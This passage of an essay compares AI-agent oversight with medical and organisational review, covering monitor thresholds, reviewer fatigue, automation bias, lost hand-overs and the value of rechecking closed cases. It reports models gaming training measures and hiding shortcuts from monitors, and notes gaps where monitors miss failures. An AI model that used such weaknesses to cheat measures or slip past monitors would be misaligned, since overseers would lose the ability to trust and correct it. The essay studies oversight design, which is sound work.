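Reviewers may also know less because nobody has shown them enough. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) examines language models that judge other models' work, and notes that standard templates leave out the policy the model being judged was supposed to follow and the tools it used. Hiding only the constraints from a judge did nearly as much damage as hiding the whole task. In one case, a judge flagged a faulty answer once it could read the three source passages.

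### Speed, silence and records

One person reviewing 120 cases a day would need more than 800 working days to review what the agents in the earlier example do in a day. According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), as decisions outpace the people who verify them, reviewers have less time for each one and begin to rely on indirect signs that all is well, until approval is only a formality. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) similarly writes that review of coding agents' work becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Management research can't provide a safe number of agents per person because, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out, the number of subordinates one manager can handle varies with the goal and the field.

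Harm from AI agents can also stay hidden permanently. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, but stolen data may never turn up anywhere its owner would look.

In other respects AI oversight is much easier to study than medicine. A GP can't see the same patient twice as if for the first time, and Burton and colleagues had to assume how many healthy patients each practice saw to separate threshold from accuracy. An AI developer can store every action and run two monitors on the same actions. Turan saved each action's risk score and could then try any threshold without running the model again. Repeating the scoring three times changed an overall measure of error only from 0.372 to 0.378. It would be hard to get such consistent scores from people, because they tire and remember earlier cases.

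A log can show what an agent sent to a website but can't restore the website as it was. If the agent dealt with another company's agent, the first agent's owner may have a record of only half the exchange. Reid and colleagues also warn that some oversight techniques depend on features of current models that may not last. Readable written reasoning is probably one such feature.

### Verdicts on seven findings

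| Finding | Mechanism | Conditions in AI oversight | Direct AI evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lower threshold trades misses for false alarms, and only better accuracy reduces both | Bad and harmless cases can look alike | Met, though base rates and costs are often unknown | Anthropic's second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but also cut detection from 93% to 83% | Likely |
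| Backlogs do harm | Cases arrive faster than a fixed staff can judge them | Met for human tiers; developers can expand AI tiers quickly | Testers stopped 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% after 50 prompts | Partial |
| Hand-overs fail | The next tier lacks context, or nobody is responsible for the case | Met unless the system passes on the context and names an owner | Judges in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* did worse without the task or its constraints | Likely |
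| People game measures | Rewards depend on a measure that covers only part of the work | Met for organisations under pressure; met for models if the measure affects training | In Google's training run, the unmentioned share of shortcuts rose from 11% to 36% | Partial |
| Standards drift when bad cases become rare | People judge against recent cases, or stop expecting to find anything | Mostly unmet for a fixed monitor; unclear for people | None | Doubtful |
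| Automation bias | A usually reliable machine replaces the reviewer's own check | Met where people see verdicts and seldom learn of mistakes | Programmers caught 28% of hidden defects in an agent's code, and 51% after feedback | Likely |
| Closed cases need checking | Nobody looks again at what the first tier closes | Met, often without later outcomes to help | The false police tip came to light only when Anthropic reread old records | Likely |

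The threshold trade-off follows almost entirely from arithmetic, so it holds for any monitor that makes mistakes. The specific numbers do not transfer. NICE's 3% threshold reflects the harm of late diagnosis and the burden of hospital tests, and the 2% yield that Burton and colleagues predicted for extra referrals reflects how common cancer is among English patients. An AI team has to work out its own threshold and expected yield.

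The findings on backlogs transfer only partly, because they depend on a fixed number of reviewers. A hospital can't quickly double its endoscopists, but a developer with money can double the number of models reading flags. Meta's delays for famous accounts are therefore a good guide to what will happen at a human tier but a poor guide to an AI one. The fall in the testers' catch rate shows that people do worse as prompts mount up, but the testers had no queue. Turan's more specific claim, that escalating more can let more danger through, still rests on an invented fatigue curve.

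Hand-overs between machines can lose cases, as letters between doctors can, even though software can forward everything. The NHS lost referrals when a software worklist treated 180 days of silence as the end of a case. Someone has to decide what the software forwards and who must answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends that each flag state why automation could not decide, what is on hold and what would restart it. Software should not always forward everything, however. Anthropic deliberately keeps the agent's own explanations from Claude Code's classifier.

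Organisations and models game measures under different conditions. English hospitals manipulated waiting times when managers' jobs depended on figures that the hospitals themselves reported and auditors rarely checked. AI developers also report most of the figures on their own monitors. If a regulator or large customers began to rank companies by the number of alerts or incidents, those figures would have consequences for developers too, and the NHS experience would apply directly. To game a measure, a model needs only a training process that rewards it for a good score, and even then it may not learn to hide anything. In *hacktrace*, a strong penalty on the cheating itself largely removed it.

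The finding on rare cases transfers least well. A monitor with fixed instructions that scores each action separately treats the nine-hundredth action like the first, so a run of harmless actions can't shift its standard. Its standard could shift if it reads a long history of earlier actions or if its developer keeps retraining it on recent human labels. Human reviewers are susceptible to the effect, since fewer than 2% of flags in the earlier example are harmful. But the experiments found shifts in opposite directions. People without feedback tended to widen their idea of a bad case, while people searching for rare targets tended to miss them. Developers can't prepare for drift without knowing its direction, but they can detect it by putting old cases back in the queue.

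That doubt doesn't apply to every kind of drift. English GPs began referring more patients without any single decision to do so, probably partly because they feared missing a cancer. An AI company can face similar pressure to escalate more, as OpenAI did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

Automation bias may be worse with AI agents than in radiology. A radiologist has nothing to gain from clearing a mammogram, but someone using a coding agent wants the work finished and has to approve the steps that finish it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the result. The direct evidence agrees with the medical experiments, although most of the studies are small and none shows how often the bias causes serious harm in ordinary work.

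The need to check closed cases applies fully to AI oversight, but medicine's best method for checking them often does not. Researchers in the MASAI trial could count cancers that appeared between screenings, while AI developers often have nothing comparable to count. OpenAI has instead compared the flags from its monitor for internal coding agents with employee reports. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and some that they had not. This is reassuring about problems people notice, but it does not show how many problems both the employees and the monitor missed. Sampling and planted cases are needed to find those.

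### The case against the comparison

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think the comparison is a mistake. Cartwright points out that three toasters on sale in Oxford, all built for the same job, differ inside. A patient with blood in the urine, an angry post and a command that deletes a folder have less in common than those toasters. Calling them all "cases" that pass a "threshold" may just describe them so abstractly that any lesson seems to fit.

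The subjects of study in AI oversight also keep changing. The national data on cancer referral took a decade to collect, during which tumours stayed much the same. A developer may replace both its agents and its monitors several times in a year, so by the time anyone has learned how reviewers behave with one generation of agents, the reviewers are working with another. Economists describe a similar problem in the Lucas critique, which Russo discusses. A model that predicts well can fail once a government acts on it, because people then change how they make decisions.

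Most importantly, the human tier may be disappearing. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did, and GPT-4 alone diagnosed better than doctors using it. OpenAI's monitor has covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and IT Brief UK reports that only about 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, raised alerts serious enough for human investigators. Companies also have a financial incentive to remove people. Anthropic says business customers who use its automated review complete about 25% more sets of code changes, though the keenest programmers may have adopted it first. If people no longer read the prompts, approval fatigue and automation bias will not occur at that tier, and years of research on pilots and radiologists will not apply to it.

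### The people who remain

People still have a role in oversight when they no longer approve routine decisions. Someone still decides what counts as harm, sets the threshold, pays for the reviewers, chooses which records to search first and reports the results to the chief executive. Those jobs are much the same at a hospital, a social media company and an AI developer, and they don't change each time a new model comes out.

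Anthropic's incidents in 2026 support this, and the failures involved would all be familiar to an NHS manager. Staff left an internet connection open by mistake, overlooked some transcripts in the first search for break-ins, and put off reviewing the tests that had produced the false police tip. A better classifier might have blocked some of the actions, but it would not have prompted anyone to look for the overlooked transcripts.

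Designs that try to replace human judgment meet the same limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which software checks legal rules as an agent acts, so people can write down much of their judgment in advance. The paper still discusses what happens when the escalation channel fails, and lists the human interface among the system's limits.

The few cases that reach people will probably be the hardest. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as the machine improves, and so are less ready when they have to step in. The investigators who receive OpenAI's alerts are in that position, at least in principle. Putting them on a rota doesn't solve this by itself, because "a name in an escalation table does not preserve operational skill" (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*).

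Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people only have to judge the results a search engine returns, but must authorise an agent's actions as they happen. The distinction is fair, but part of their evidence that oversight wears people down comes from users' own accounts and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. The raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study did become noticeably more accurate with practice, though Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session. Adaptation probably depends on whether reviewers find out about their mistakes, which an organisation can arrange.

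This answer makes a stronger case for applying the findings about organisations to AI oversight than for applying those about individual reviewers. It gives no reason to expect effects of the same size. If people review only a handful of cases a year, an experiment on 50 mammograms is a weak guide to how well they will perform.

The remaining lessons would matter at least as much if the human tier disappeared. People sometimes notice failures that no monitor was built to find. Anthropic's testers did this rarely, but they stopped a few dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. A company that stops asking its users has to spend more on reviewing samples of closed cases to find such failures.
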